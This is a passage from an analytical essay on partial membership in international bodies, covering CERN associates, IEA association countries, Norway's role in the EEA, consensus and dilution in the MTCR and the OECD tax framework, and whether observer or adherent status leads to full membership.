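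Latvia, for example, pays to be a regular associate of CERN under a 2021 agreement, published on Latvia's legislation website, Likumi.lv, as the *Agreement Between the Republic of Latvia and the European Organization for Nuclear Research*. In return, its scientists may take part in CERN's research programme, its citizens may apply for fixed-term jobs, and its companies may bid for contracts. Latvia may ask to speak in the council. If it expresses an opinion in the finance committee on a matter that goes to a vote, the committee must record the opinion and send it to the council.

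However, the agreement also commits Latvia to the obligations that follow from the decisions of CERN's governing bodies. A CERN associate thus accepts decisions on which it cannot vote, while an OECD Associate takes part in decisions and can then opt out of them. This difference would matter more if CERN's decisions covered how Latvia regulates its companies, but they concern budgets, staff and experiments.

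The value of Latvia's contracts and jobs may not, in principle, exceed its yearly contribution. CERN keeps a running total and can stop considering Latvian bids and job applicants when the total nears the limit. This prevents a state that pays a tenth of the normal contribution from receiving a full member's share of contracts and jobs.

A small country can also end up paying more than the 10% rate, because CERN requires a minimum contribution from associates. It set the minimum at 1 million Swiss francs in 2019 and has since adjusted it for rising costs. As a full member, Slovenia would have paid about 3.1 million francs, according to the Slovenian news agency STA's *Slovenia's CERN membership pushed back, task force to visit in February*. Latvia's economy is smaller than Slovenia's, so 10% of its full share would be less than 310,000 francs, but it must pay the minimum, which is more than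 three times that.

The council reviews each regular associate about every five years. It sends a team to check whether the state still meets the criteria, and can end the status if it does not. Latvia can also ask to leave, and its departure would normally take effect at the end of the following financial year.

CERN has not strictly enforced the five-year limit on the stage before membership. Slovenia entered that stage in July 2017 and became a member only in 2025, although STA's *Bill ready to ratify CERN associate membership agreement* reported that the country's government expected the transition to take no more than five years. By 2024 Slovenia was paying 80% of the full fee and still had no vote. The rising fee gives a state a reason to finish the process, but much of the timing depends on the council.

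Cyprus stayed in the preparatory stage even longer. It entered in April 2016, and a CERN team that visited in March 2022 to assess its readiness found that it met most of the criteria but that its community of particle physicists needed to grow and receive more funding. The council then created a way for states in the preparatory stage to become regular associates, and Cyprus asked to use it in March 2024. CERN's *Council Resolution on the Admission of the Republic of Cyprus* (2025) records its transfer. Without that option, the members would have had to admit a state they considered unready, remove it, or keep extending a temporary status.

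CERN also still has observers. In 2010 the council decided to phase out observer status for states, but Japan and the United States continue to hold it in connection with the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's largest accelerator. CERN says it has usually given the status to states that made significant contributions to its infrastructure. Neither country has become an associate. Both can already work at CERN under cooperation agreements, and a yearly contribution based on national income could be expensive for an economy as large as that of the United States.

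### India and the International Energy Agency

The International Energy Agency (IEA) uses a similar word for a much looser relationship. Oil-importing countries founded the agency in 1974, after the Arab oil embargo. Members must hold oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of their net imports and can release them together in an emergency. In 2015 the agency began to admit non-members as "association countries", with China among the first. These countries exchange data with the agency, receive training and policy advice, and attend some of its meetings. They do not vote on its governing board and have no duty to hold or release oil stocks.

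By the definitions used here, an IEA association country is closer to an observer with a work programme than to an OECD Associate, because it has no share in decisions, even on a narrow subject. The status still gives the IEA a working relationship with some of the world's largest energy consumers, whose data it needs for its forecasts.

India became an association country in 2017 and sent the IEA's ministers a formal request for full membership in October 2023, according to The National's *India begins talks with IEA for full membership* (2024). In February 2024, ministers from the 31 member countries agreed to start discussions (IEA, 2024). Two years later, India still had no admission date. A summary of the February 2026 ministers' meeting welcomed "recent developments in India's membership discussions" without describing them (IEA, 2026).

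India's largest obstacle is the IEA's founding agreement, which allows only OECD countries to join. *India's Bid to Join the IEA* (2026), by the Indian coaching company Vajiram & Ravi, explains that the members would have to amend the agreement to admit India. Colombia, which the ministers welcomed in 2026 as the next member, already belongs to the OECD. Brazil, which began the accession process at the same meeting, is negotiating to join the OECD. India is not negotiating to join, so it depends on the members being willing to change their rules.

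To become a full member, India would also have to meet the requirement on oil stocks. Votes on the governing board depend partly on oil consumption, and India consumes more oil than any member except the United States, so its admission would probably reduce the other members' voting weight. Association avoids these problems but leaves one of the largest oil importers outside the agency's emergency system.

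### How the European Economic Area makes rules

Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein follow far more outside rules than any state discussed so far. They belong to the European Economic Area (EEA), which extends the European Union's single market to them. Their companies can sell goods and services throughout the EU, and their citizens can live and work there. In return, the three countries apply the EU's single market laws, including those adopted after they joined. The EEA agreement took effect in 1994, and Liechtenstein joined in 1995. The agreement does not cover the EU's common policies on farming, fisheries and external trade.

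A new EU law reaches Norway in several steps:

1. The European Commission drafts the law. Under Article 99 of the EEA Agreement, it must consult experts from the three countries in the same way as experts from EU member states.
2. The EU's member governments and the European Parliament amend and adopt the law. Norway has no seat or vote in either body, although its diplomats can lobby those who do.
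3. The EEA Joint Committee decides whether to add the law to the agreement. The EU and the three countries must all agree, and the three must speak "with one voice".
4. If the law requires a change to national legislation, Norway's parliament has to approve it.
5. The EFTA Surveillance Authority, a body separate from the EU, checks whether Norway applies the law. It can take Norway to the EFTA Court, whose judgments are binding.

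The three countries have most influence while officials are drafting a law and much less once politicians start to bargain. Article 100 also lets their experts take part in preparing many of the detailed rules that the Commission later adopts to carry out a law. This can matter a great deal in technical fields such as food safety or shipping, where Norway has expertise that the Commission needs. It helps less when EU governments disagree about a law and settle the matter among themselves.

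The Joint Committee gives each of the three countries a formal right to refuse new laws. Because the three must take a common position, Liechtenstein, with about 40,000 inhabitants, could stop the EEA from adopting a law that Norway wanted. But if the committee cannot agree within a set period, Article 102 provisionally suspends the part of the agreement that the new law affects, unless the committee decides otherwise. A dispute over one banking law could therefore reduce Norwegian banks' access to the EU market.

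In 2008 the EU adopted a law that opened postal services to more competition. Norway's Labour-led government announced in 2011 that it would not accept the law, but the Conservative-led government that took office in 2013 reversed the decision. Norway delayed the law for several years without losing any market access. This is weak evidence about what Norway would lose by refusing a law permanently, because the EU never had to respond to a lasting refusal.

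### Associates or adherents?

The three EEA countries resemble adherents because they follow rules that other states adopt. Unlike MTCR adherents, they have not promised to apply all future changes. Each new law binds Norway only after the Joint Committee has agreed to it, but it then becomes a legal obligation that a court can enforce.

Norway and the other EFTA states in the EEA resemble associates because the EU admits their experts, on stated conditions, to its continuing work. The EEA Agreement also describes itself as an "agreement of association". But while an OECD Associate such as Egypt takes part in the committee's decision and can then opt out, Norway takes no part in the EU's decision and could lose part of the agreement if it opts out.

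Norway is a party to the EEA Agreement with every right it grants, including the right to block decisions in the Joint Committee. Neither "associate" nor "adherent" therefore describes its status under that treaty. Norway is a partial participant only in the EU's own lawmaking. "Associate" fits that role better because Norway has regular access to the drafting, which an adherent lacks. Norway has no share in the EU's decisions, but it takes part in the later decision on whether to accept what the EU has adopted.

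The same distinction would matter for any agreement that left technical rules to a smaller group. States outside that group could vote on whether the rules applied to them, but not on their content. How useful this right to refuse is depends on what happens to a state that uses it.

### Is it undemocratic to follow rules without a vote?

*Outside and Inside*, a 2012 official review of Norway's agreements with the EU, describes the country's lack of representation as a serious democratic problem. The review committee, led by the lawyer Fredrik Sejersted, estimated that Norway had adopted about three quarters of EU legislation through the EEA and other agreements. Norwegians cannot vote out the politicians who write these laws. Their parliament can accept or reject a law but cannot amend it, and the debate often comes after the EU has settled the text. The committee also found that the agreements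 had largely served Norway's interests.

The usual reply is that these countries chose their position. Norway's parliament approved the EEA Agreement in October 1992 by 130 votes to 35, and Liechtenstein's voters approved it in two referendums. They could have refused, as Switzerland did after its voters narrowly rejected the agreement in December 1992. Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway can each leave with twelve months' notice. Norway could also have gained a vote in the EU by joining, but its voters rejected membership in 1994 by 52% to 48%.

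The referendum result supports this reply less than it appears to. Many Norwegians who voted against EU membership also opposed the EEA, and Norway has never held a referendum on the EEA itself. The parliament that approved the agreement in 1992 also could not know which laws the EU would pass over the next three decades. Leaving has become harder since then, because companies have invested and people have moved expecting the agreement to continue.

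Market access is the stronger part of the defence. The EU buys most of Norway's exports, and Norwegian exporters would have to meet EU product standards whatever the country's status. Switzerland has often copied EU rules into its own law for this reason, without the consultation rights that the EEA gives Norway. For a small economy next to a very large one, the realistic alternative may be to follow many of the same rules with even less influence. The argument is weaker for laws that mainly affect life inside Norway, such as those on working conditions or postal deliveries.

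The three countries also pay for their access. They have agreed to provide about EUR 3.3 billion for 2021–2028, most of it from Norway, to reduce social and economic inequalities in the EU's poorer member states. Norway's government can tell voters what the country gets for the money, but the payment makes it harder to present the arrangement as one that equals chose freely.

Some proposals answer the objection by making partial status temporary. Maillard (2024), in a paper for the Jacques Delors Institute, a European think tank, proposed recognising countries that have made substantial progress in negotiations to join the EU as "associated states", a transitional and reversible status. A country that followed rules without a vote for a few years would at least have the prospect of gaining one. This would not help Norway, whose voters have twice rejected EU membership.

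Norway's consent to EU laws is real only to the extent that its politicians can still refuse them, and the evidence that they can is mixed. By the time of a second official review in 2024, Norway had never formally blocked an EU law in the Joint Committee, perhaps because it agreed with most of them or because it feared the consequences. But in January 2025, the Centre Party left the governing coalition because the Labour Party planned to adopt three EU energy directives. Norwegian politicians clearly did not regard acceptance as automatic, although by then they could only accept or reject the directives.

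## What it means to dilute decision-making

Full members often resist admitting more states because they fear dilution, which means the body becomes less able to decide quickly, set strict rules or keep information confidential as participation grows. A new participant can dilute decision-making in five ways: by gaining the power to block decisions, reducing the weight of every other vote, pushing the body towards weaker rules, widening access to secrets, or slowing down meetings. Most partial participants cause only some of these problems.

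| Form of dilution | Observers | Adherents | Associates |
|---|---|---|---|
| More states able to block | No | No | Only where they share in decisions by consensus |
| Less weight for each vote | No | No | Only where they vote |
| Weaker rules | Sometimes, by persuading full members | Possibly, if the core softens its rules to attract them | Yes, if the body needs their consent |
| Wider exposure of secrets | Yes, unless the body excludes them from closed sessions | Slightly, through briefings | Yes, in the work they join |
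| Slower meetings | Somewhat, if they may speak | Hardly | Yes, in the work they join |

### How consensus becomes harder with more members

Suppose a body decides by consensus and each full member independently accepts a proposal with probability 0.98. With *n* members, the probability that nobody objects is 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>. The table applies this formula to the MTCR, which began with seven partners and now has 35 partners and four adherents. The last column shows what would happen if a proposal could pass despite one objection.

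| Participants | Chance of consensus | Chance of at most one objection |
|---|---|---|
| 7 full members | 87% | 99% |
| 35 full members | 49% | 85% |
| 39 full members | 45% | 82% |
| 35 full members and 4 adherents | 49% | 85% |

Among 35 members, a proposal that each would almost certainly accept still fails about half the time. Making the four adherents full members would lower the chance of success by about four percentage points, while keeping them as adherents leaves it unchanged.

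The model overestimates the effect of size because states do not decide independently. If the 35 partners formed five groups whose members always agreed with each other, the chance of consensus would be 90%, and a newcomer that always sided with one of the groups would not reduce it. Estonia, Latvia and Cyprus would probably take the same position as the 18 EU countries already in the MTCR on most questions, so admitting them would reduce the chance of consensus by less than the table suggests.

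The model also treats objections as random. If they were random, the sponsors of a failed proposal could try again, and with 35 members they would succeed at least once in three attempts about 87% of the time. But a determined opponent objects every time, so a body of seven with one such member can decide less than a body of 100 without one. Which states join therefore matters a great deal. Even adding one member that accepted half of all proposals to the existing 35 would reduce the chance of consensus from 49% to 25%.

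Finally, members bargain. Sponsors can amend a proposal or offer an opponent something in return, so many proposals that would fail in the model pass in practice, often in a weaker form. Governments may also drop ideas they expect another member to veto. A list of failed proposals would therefore understate how much the veto matters.

### Majority and weighted voting

If the MTCR decided by a two-thirds majority, the same proposal would pass more than 99.9% of the time with either 35 or 39 members. Adding the four members would instead dilute each existing member's share of the vote from 2.9% to 2.6%, assuming one vote each.

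Weighted voting can reduce this loss if the newcomers are small. In the International Monetary Fund, votes depend largely on each country's financial contribution, so admitting a small economy barely changes the other members' share of the votes. A large newcomer has more effect, as India would in the International Energy Agency. Weighting can also give one member a veto. The United States has about 16.5% of the votes in the Fund, and some major decisions need 85%, so it can block them alone.

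The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime* suggests that the MTCR could make some decisions by a majority or two-thirds vote. The paper also proposes admitting more states, possibly including China and Pakistan, and argues that the new voting rule could offset the difficulty of reaching consensus in a larger group. The partners would presumably need consensus to change the voting rule, so a state that benefits from its veto could block the change.

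Majority voting is also less useful in a voluntary arrangement. A majority could add a rocket component to the MTCR's list, but it could not make an outvoted government refuse export licences for that component. Consensus at least shows that no partner openly rejects the rule. It also makes existing rules harder to relax, as when the partners declined to adopt the American proposals on drones.

### Weaker rules, leaks and longer meetings

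A newcomer with a veto can demand a softer rule in return for its consent. A state without a veto has to persuade others, as the United States did at Kampala, where it won agreed interpretations but no change to the definition of aggression. Adherents could also lead to softer rules if the core relaxed them to attract more adherents. There is no sign of this in the MTCR, which required more of new adherents in 2019 than in 2017. The pressure to relax its drone rules came from the United States, a founding member.

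An observer who hears the same discussions and receives the same documents as a full member can leak just as much, even without a vote. The Nuclear Suppliers Group keeps its deliberations confidential but gives the European Commission a permanent observer seat. According to the EU's diplomatic service, EEAS, the EU used that seat to attend all three meetings of the group's consultative body in 2025. The Missile Technology Control Regime avoids this problem by having no observers, while OECD committees can close sensitive discussions to most non-members.

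Members may share less information if they distrust one another. The Arms Control Association cites a 2002 finding by the US Government Accountability Office that 65% of MTCR members were failing to report refused exports on time. This is weak evidence that members feared leaks, because overworked licensing offices could also explain the delays.

Larger meetings take longer. If every delegation speaks for five minutes on one item, 35 delegations need about three hours and 147 need more than twelve. Technical work may suffer more than formal debate. Alberque and Wright (2021), in *Revitalizing the Missile Technology Control Regime*, argue that limited membership lets the MTCR's three expert groups work in great detail. Observers add to speaking time, although many bodies let them speak only after the members have finished. Adherents that attend only outreach meetings do not lengthen the plenary,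 but officials still have to prepare briefings for them.

Large bodies often avoid long meetings by letting a smaller group negotiate first, but this makes a seat in the full meeting less valuable to states outside that group.

### Deadlock in the MTCR

The MTCR grew from seven partners to 32 in little more than a decade, but it has admitted only Bulgaria, India and South Korea since 1998. Partners have used the consensus rule to hold up some applications for reasons unrelated to missiles. Alberque and Wright give the example of Italy, which blocked India's application during a dispute over India's arrest of two Italian servicemen. India joined in 2016, and no state has joined since.

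Nine EU countries are still candidates for MTCR membership: Croatia, Cyprus, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia. The EEAS says their applications have long been blocked. EU law already applies the MTCR's guidelines and control list in all nine, so the dispute is not about whether they have adopted the rules.

Russia held the regime's rotating chair when it launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Brockmann writes in *The multilateral export control regimes*, a chapter of the SIPRI yearbook, that most partners stopped working with Russia, including the officials who led the expert groups. The Russian chair still made official visits to Belarus, the United Arab Emirates, Vietnam, Mexico and Pakistan, largely without those officials.

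All the partners attended the October 2022 plenary in Switzerland, which took over the chair. They agreed on a few editorial changes and clarifications to the Annex but not on a public statement. In 2023 they again failed to agree on a statement, and apparently on who would chair the regime from 2024, according to the following year's edition of the same chapter, Brockmann and Héau's *The multilateral export control regimes*. The partners held no plenary in 2025 because they could not agree on a chair, the EEAS reports.

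Russia has also vetoed new items on the control lists of the MTCR, the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Wassenaar Arrangement, according to a June 2026 analysis by SIPRI. SIPRI adds that negotiations on new items often take a long time even without a Russian veto.

The number of members does not explain this deadlock. The Australia Group has 43 participants, so the simple model gives it a 42% chance of consensus, compared with 49% for the MTCR. Yet the group, which does not include Russia, added four marine toxins to its control lists in July 2022 and strongly condemned Russia's actions in Ukraine. The contrast suggests that one determined opponent hinders consensus more than eight additional members do, although the Australia Group also covers different goods and has a permanent chair.

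Procedure also matters. The Wassenaar Arrangement includes both Russia and Ukraine, but its chair issues a statement after the annual plenary without needing consensus on the text. The MTCR's partners could adopt a similar practice without changing how they decide on the control list.

Some governments have bypassed the vetoes. Several EU countries imposed national controls on items that the regimes could not agree on, and in September 2025 the EU added those items to its common list. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, from its 2026 yearbook, describes a growing number of states adopting controls that the Wassenaar Arrangement had discussed but not approved. The deadlocked regimes therefore still help governments decide what to control.

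This solution works less well for adherents. Estonia, Latvia and Cyprus must apply the EU's additions because they are EU members, but Kazakhstan has promised to follow only the MTCR's own list. An adherent cannot deadlock the regime, but a deadlock makes its promise to accept future changes less valuable.

### The Inclusive Framework on tax

The OECD/G20 Inclusive Framework on Base Erosion and Profit Shifting has many more members than the MTCR. It deals with multinational companies that shift profits to low-tax countries. The OECD set it up in 2016 to bring other countries into negotiations that its own members had dominated. Countries outside the OECD join as associates but have the same formal standing as OECD members. When Kuwait joined, for instance, the OECD's *Kuwait joins the Inclusive Framework on BEPS* (2023) described the country as working "on an equal footing" with all the other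 members.

The framework had 147 members in January 2026, more than 100 of them outside the OECD. By the simple model, a group of that size would reach consensus only about 5% of the time. The framework has nevertheless made two major agreements in five years.

According to KPMG's *Inclusive Framework BEPS agreement* (2021), 136 of the 140 members at the time agreed on a two-part plan in October 2021. Pillar One would move the right to tax some profits of very large multinationals to the countries where they have customers. Pillar Two set a global minimum tax of 15% on large multinationals. Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and Sri Lanka did not agree.

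Four refusals among 140 members is close to the 2% rate in the model. Under strict consensus, any one of them would have stopped the agreement, but the other members went ahead. Bloomberg Tax's *OECD Statement on Pillars One and Two Leaves Many Questions Unanswered* judged that the four were unlikely to cause significant problems for a nearly global plan. The Kenya Revenue Authority's *What is the Inclusive Framework?* explains that Kenya had technical objections and feared losing revenue, but remained an active member of the framework. Kenya and Nigeria joined a further statement in July 2023, but Pakistan and Sri Lanka again did not.

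Estonia, Hungary and Ireland, which are OECD members, had more success in 2021. Baker McKenzie's *International* reports that they refused to join an earlier version in July, then agreed in the last 24 hours before the October announcement, after securing the concessions they wanted. Ireland, for example, wanted the minimum rate to be 15% instead of the July text's "at least 15%". EU tax laws need the agreement of every member government, so any of the three could have kept the minimum tax out of EU law, while Kenya had no comparable power.

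### The exemption for American companies

Associates had even less influence over the terms for American companies. In June 2025 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, persuaded the other G7 countries to exempt those companies. In exchange, he got Republicans in Congress to drop a planned "revenge tax", as Transport Topics reports. All the G7 countries are OECD members, so no associate took part in that bargain. The Inclusive Framework then had to agree on rules to carry it out.

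Under the 2021 plan, a country may first collect extra tax on profits earned in its own territory until the rate reaches 15%. If it does not, the parent company's country may collect the difference. If neither does, other countries where the group operates may collect it.

The January 2026 package leaves the domestic top-up in place. But it exempts multinationals based in countries with qualifying tax systems from top-ups collected elsewhere, according to the OECD's *Global Anti-Base Erosion Model Rules (Pillar Two)* (2021, since updated). The justification for exempting American groups is that US law already taxes their domestic and foreign profits sufficiently, as Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System and New Safe Harbors* (2026) explains.

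Suppose an American company pays 5% tax on its profits in a country without a domestic top-up. Under the original plan, France could have collected some of the missing tax if the company also operated there. The new package prevents this, although the low-tax country can still introduce its own top-up.

The exemption met resistance, mainly from OECD members. Pinner (2025), in *Estonia Blocks OECD Adopting US' Global Min. Tax Exemption*, reported that Estonia's formal objection had stopped its adoption for the time being. Estonia could do this even though EU law lets it postpone the minimum tax until 2030. MHA, a British accounting firm, also mentions press reports that China, Poland and the Czech Republic objected. China is an associate in the framework, so associates were not entirely passive.

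Estonia and the Czech Republic dropped their opposition on 18 December, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Estonia, Czechia Drop Opposition to Revised Minimum Tax Deal* (2025). The negotiators missed their year-end deadline, but all 147 members had agreed on the package by 5 January 2026. The package includes a later review of whether the arrangement keeps competition fair.

In both negotiations, the clearest concessions went to OECD members. Negotiators weakened the rules mostly to satisfy governments that would have taken part even without the expansion. The large number of associates may have slowed the negotiations, but it is hard to say by how much, because G7 and EU governments also disagreed among themselves.

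### Equal standing and unequal influence

Corlin Christensen, Hearson and Randriamanalina (2020), in *At the Table, Off the Menu*, examined whether lower-income countries had gained influence by joining the framework. They relied mainly on 48 interviews with negotiators, policymakers and others involved in the talks. They concluded that the expansion by itself had increased developing countries' influence far less than the membership figures implied. Some of the obstacles to their influence arise in most international negotiations, while others come from how the OECD works.

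One common obstacle is poor coordination between politicians and tax specialists. Good Authority, a political science website, describes how political appointees in Zambia negotiated tax treaties in the 1970s without considering the effect on revenue. By the 2000s, revenue officials wanted to renegotiate the treaties but could not interest their political superiors. Lower-income countries also tend to join multilateral negotiations late, when it is harder to change the basic approach.

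Interviews with participants are a reasonable way to study private negotiations, but negotiators may exaggerate their successes or blame the procedure for their failures. The interviews also took place before the 2021 agreement. The later G7 bargain over American companies supports the study's conclusion, because governments settled the main terms outside the framework. Eurodad's *Who is really at the table when global tax rules get decided?*, a briefing by a network of campaign groups, had already questioned whether countries really negotiated the rules within the framework.

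Adding over 100 countries did not paralyse the Inclusive Framework, but this was partly because most of them had little power to block decisions despite their equal standing. An organisation that gave its associates real equality could expect more interference with its decisions.

### Do more participants improve decisions?

Advocates of broad participation argue that it can improve decisions because more members bring more information. The Condorcet jury theorem makes this argument precise. If one of two options is correct and each member independently chooses it with probability 0.6, a majority vote among seven members will be right about 71% of the time, and one among 35 members about 89% of the time. Adding members therefore makes majority decisions more accurate, though it also makes consensus harder to reach.

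The theorem applies to treaties only to a limited extent, because governments often disagree about what they want rather than about the facts. Members that rely on the same intelligence or expert advice also make similar mistakes, so adding them brings little new information. If members are right less than half the time, adding more of them makes the majority more likely to be wrong. A body can also use information from a state without giving it a vote. Zambia's tax officials, for example, could explain as observers how a rule would work in a poor country, though this would help only if the members listened.

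Broad participation may also make states more willing to accept the rules. Alberque and Wright report that some countries outside the MTCR regard it as a cartel, because its members can trade missile technology with each other and keep developing their own missiles. SIPRI describes three UN resolutions that criticise "undue" export restrictions, and many states see these resolutions as an attack on the export control regimes. India and Mexico were sceptical of the regimes before they joined one or more of them. Membership may have changed their attitude, but both governments had already decided to join.

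The tax negotiations suggest that giving countries a seat is not enough to make them accept the outcome. In September 2021 the G-24, a group of developing countries, warned that the deal would "not be sustainable even in the medium run" unless they received a fair share of its benefits (Connolly, 2021, *G-24 warns that global tax deal will fail without better terms*). Many of its members already belonged to the Inclusive Framework. Governments have since begun negotiating a separate UN convention on tax. Law360's *Nations Defend UN Tax Pact Requiring Treaty Renegotiations* reports that some of them support an obligation to renegotiate existing tax treaties to fit the convention.

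Acceptance by outsiders matters most when the rules' effectiveness depends on what those outsiders do. The minimum tax could start without Kenya because other countries could tax most of the companies involved. A missile export regime is weakened more if a major supplier stays outside, because that supplier can sell what the members refuse to export. Giving such a state a share in decisions may be worth some delay, but a veto would also let it block future restrictions on its own exports.

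## Whether partial status leads to full membership

There are two rival accounts of how partial status affects a state's chances of later joining the body. On the stepping-stone account, joining becomes easier because the state's officials write the necessary laws, learn the procedures and gain the members' trust. On the substitute account, the state has less reason to accept the burdens of joining because it already gets much of what it wants, such as market access or information, without doing so. If the substitute account is right, a body that offers partial status to attract future members may end up with fewer of them.

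### Why later membership proves little

The effect of partial status is hard to measure because states choose whether to seek it. Suppose 20 states are outside a body. Ten are keen to join and each has an 80% chance of eventually doing so, while the other ten are reluctant and each has a 10% chance. Eight keen states and two reluctant ones become observers, and observer status doesn't change any state's chances. On average, 66% of the observers will join, compared with 24% of the others, so the status would look very effective even though it had no effect.

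Something like this happened in the European Economic Area. Austria, Finland and Sweden took part for one year, 1994, and then joined the EU. But all three had applied to the EU before the EEA Agreement took effect, so the agreement cannot explain why they applied. Norway had also applied, but its voters rejected membership in 1994, when the country was already in the single market. That fits the view that partial status substitutes for full membership, but Norwegians had also voted against joining in 1972, more than 20 years before the EEA existed.

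Selection can also make partial status look harmful. If states settle for adherence after members refuse their applications, few adherents will become members, even if adherence does nothing to hold them back. It therefore matters whether each state that remains outside wanted to join and whether a member refused it.

Better evidence would come from comparing similar states with and without the status, or from a body that changed the terms for its existing partial participants. CERN did this when it began to phase out observer status for states. Israel, an observer at the time, later became a member, and India and Turkey became associates, while the United States and Japan, which kept a form of observer status, became neither. This gives some support to the view that partial status substitutes for membership. However, CERN also opened membership to countries outside Europe at the same time,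 which may have mattered more than the loss of observer status.

### South Korea and India

The export control regimes offer several cases of states that followed the rules from outside and wanted to join.

| State and body | Followed the rules from outside | Result | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, MTCR | Before 2001 | Joined in 2001 | Dispute with the United States over missile range |
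| India, MTCR | Announced in 2005 | Joined in 2016 | Italy's veto in 2015 |
| India, Nuclear Suppliers Group | Promised before its 2008 trade waiver | Applied in 2016, still outside | China and several other members |
| Estonia and Latvia, MTCR | Formal adherents by April 2017 | Still candidates | At least one partner, not publicly identified |
| Kazakhstan, MTCR | Formal adherent from October 2017 | Hoped to join in 2004, still outside | No consensus, reasons not public |

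South Korea declared that it would follow the MTCR's rules before it joined, but an agreement with the United States probably did more to get it admitted. A 1979 understanding between the two governments limited South Korean missiles to a range of 180 km. In January 2001 they agreed to raise the limit to 300 km with a 500 kg payload, and South Korea joined the regime two months later. By 2003 it belonged to all four main export control regimes, according to the US government's *2003 Report on Foreign Policy-Based Export Controls* (2003).

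India took 11 years to move from adherence to membership. NTI records that the MTCR's partners welcomed India's plan to adhere in 2005, that President Obama backed its entry in November 2010, and that Italy vetoed its application in October 2015. The veto arose from a dispute over two Italian servicemen, which had nothing to do with missiles. India joined in June 2016, a month after its Supreme Court let the second serviceman go home.

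India's change of attitude is better evidence for the stepping-stone account. SIPRI notes that Brazil and India both strongly opposed the MTCR before they joined. But India promised to follow the missile and nuclear guidelines in a 2005 bargain with the United States that also promised India access to civilian nuclear trade. That bargain could explain both India's adherence and American support for its later applications.

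According to The Wire, India applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group in a letter dated 10 May 2016, and Pakistan followed within days. India already had the main practical benefit of membership through the 2008 trade waiver, so on the substitute account it should have had little reason to apply. Its reasons apparently went beyond trade. The Daily Signal, a conservative American outlet, argued that membership would establish India's non-proliferation credentials and give it a role in setting the rules. CAPSS (2026), an Indian think tank, lists strategic legitimacy and access to advanced nuclear technology among India's aims.

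The Nuclear Suppliers Group did not reach consensus on India's application at its June 2016 plenary in Seoul (Kimball, *Nuclear Suppliers Divided on Indian Bid*, 2016). China objected that India had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Diplomatic sources quoted in Business Standard's *India's NSG dream hits the Great Wall of China (Roundup)* named seven other members that supported the objection, including Brazil, Norway and South Africa. The application was still pending when Hibbs wrote *Will India and Pakistan Ever Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?* (2024). India has since passed a law that makes it easier for foreign nuclear companies to enter its market, but China was still the main obstacle to its membership in early 2026, according to EurAsian Times' *China's "Nuclear Veto" Remains India's Greatest NSG Obstacle*.

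India's record in the other export control regimes also suggests that China's veto, rather than India's export controls, has kept India out of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. India joined the Missile Technology Control Regime in June 2016, the Wassenaar Arrangement in December 2017 and the Australia Group in January 2018. China belongs to none of these three, and India's export control system was the same in every case. The comparison is imperfect because the Non-Proliferation Treaty matters more to a group that controls nuclear exports, and India could join that treaty only by giving up its nuclear weapons.

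### The states that remain adherents

Estonia is outside the MTCR despite trying to join. Its *Strategic Goods Commission Activity Report 2015* described "enhanced efforts" to join that year but reported no breakthrough at the Rotterdam plenary. Estonia already belonged to the three other regimes. Latvia also belongs to all three, according to *Latvia Export Control Information*, a page from BIS, the American export control agency. Both countries are among the nine EU members whose MTCR candidacies are blocked, and the EEAS's *Implementation Progress Report 2025* does not name the partner blocking them.

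Russia is an obvious suspect. Montenegro's government blames Russia for blocking its similar application to the Wassenaar Arrangement, and says Montenegro meets every formal condition (The Geopost, *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control*, 2025). But in April 2017 the Russian foreign ministry said that it favoured having more states in the MTCR, according to TASS. That statement doesn't rule Russia out, because a government can support expansion in general and still object to particular applicants.

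Kazakhstan wanted to join the MTCR long before it became an adherent. According to SIPRI, the MTCR created its formal adherence procedure only in 2014, ten years after the partners first passed over Kazakhstan. Adherence looks like a second choice for a state that could not become a member. Kazakhstan seems to have been competent enough to join, at least in nuclear matters, since it took the chair of the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2019 and hosted its plenary, according to an earlier edition of Brockmann's yearbook chapter.

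The nine EU candidates allow a rough test of whether adherence helps a country join, because they all apply the same export controls but only Cyprus, Estonia and Latvia are formal adherents. None of the nine has joined, so adherence has given the three no visible advantage, though it might help them if the obstruction ended.

SIPRI recommends that the partners offer adherents more benefits to attract more of them. If partial status substitutes for membership, this could weaken adherents' interest in joining. The risk is small for Estonia and Latvia, because something other than a lack of interest has kept them out. SIPRI also found that the partners had not agreed on what membership and adherence were supposed to achieve. Without such an agreement, they can hardly design adherence to lead to membership.

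### The World Trade Organization's five-year rule

The World Trade Organization (WTO) requires all observer governments except the Holy See to start accession negotiations within five years of becoming observers, according to a note on its 2006 list of observers. Turkmenistan accepted this condition when it became an observer in July 2020 (WTO, 2020). Members agreed to set up a working party on its accession in February 2022, well before the deadline (WTO, *Annual Report 2023*, 2023). The rule is meant to produce this outcome, but a government that accepts such a condition has probably already thought about applying.

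Starting negotiations is much easier than finishing them. Equatorial Guinea applied in 2007 but took about 15 years to submit the memorandum on its trade rules that starts the detailed work. Bosnia and Herzegovina began negotiating in July 1999. The WTO's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) describes a February 2018 working party meeting as the first in nearly five years, although Bosnia had by then concluded all but one of its bilateral market access negotiations. Talks resumed after a 12-year break with Belarus and a 13-year break with Sudan, according to the WTO (2017).

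Of the 31 governments on the 2006 list, not counting the Holy See, 14 had joined by the end of 2024, including Vietnam, Russia, Kazakhstan and Afghanistan. The other 17, among them Algeria, Iran and Serbia, had been observers for at least 18 years. This gives a rough success rate, but without a comparable group of states that never became observers, it cannot show whether observing helped.

Either side can cause the delay. *WTO Accessions*, an American government guide, explains that accession has no fixed schedule and that its pace depends on how quickly an applicant changes its laws. But an applicant must also agree its terms with the members, who approve accessions by consensus. Iran applied in 1996, and the United States blocked the start of its accession process until 2005. A deadline for starting talks has little force when a member can block them.

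States have a strong reason to join the WTO because observers have no right to its main benefits. Members must generally give one another's goods the same tariff treatment, and they can bring trade disputes before WTO panels. The WTO (2015) argues that the steady growth in its membership suggests the "cost of exclusion" outweighs the "cost of joining". This plausibly explains why states apply, but they would have the same incentive if the WTO had no observers.

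### Evaluation by the Financial Action Task Force

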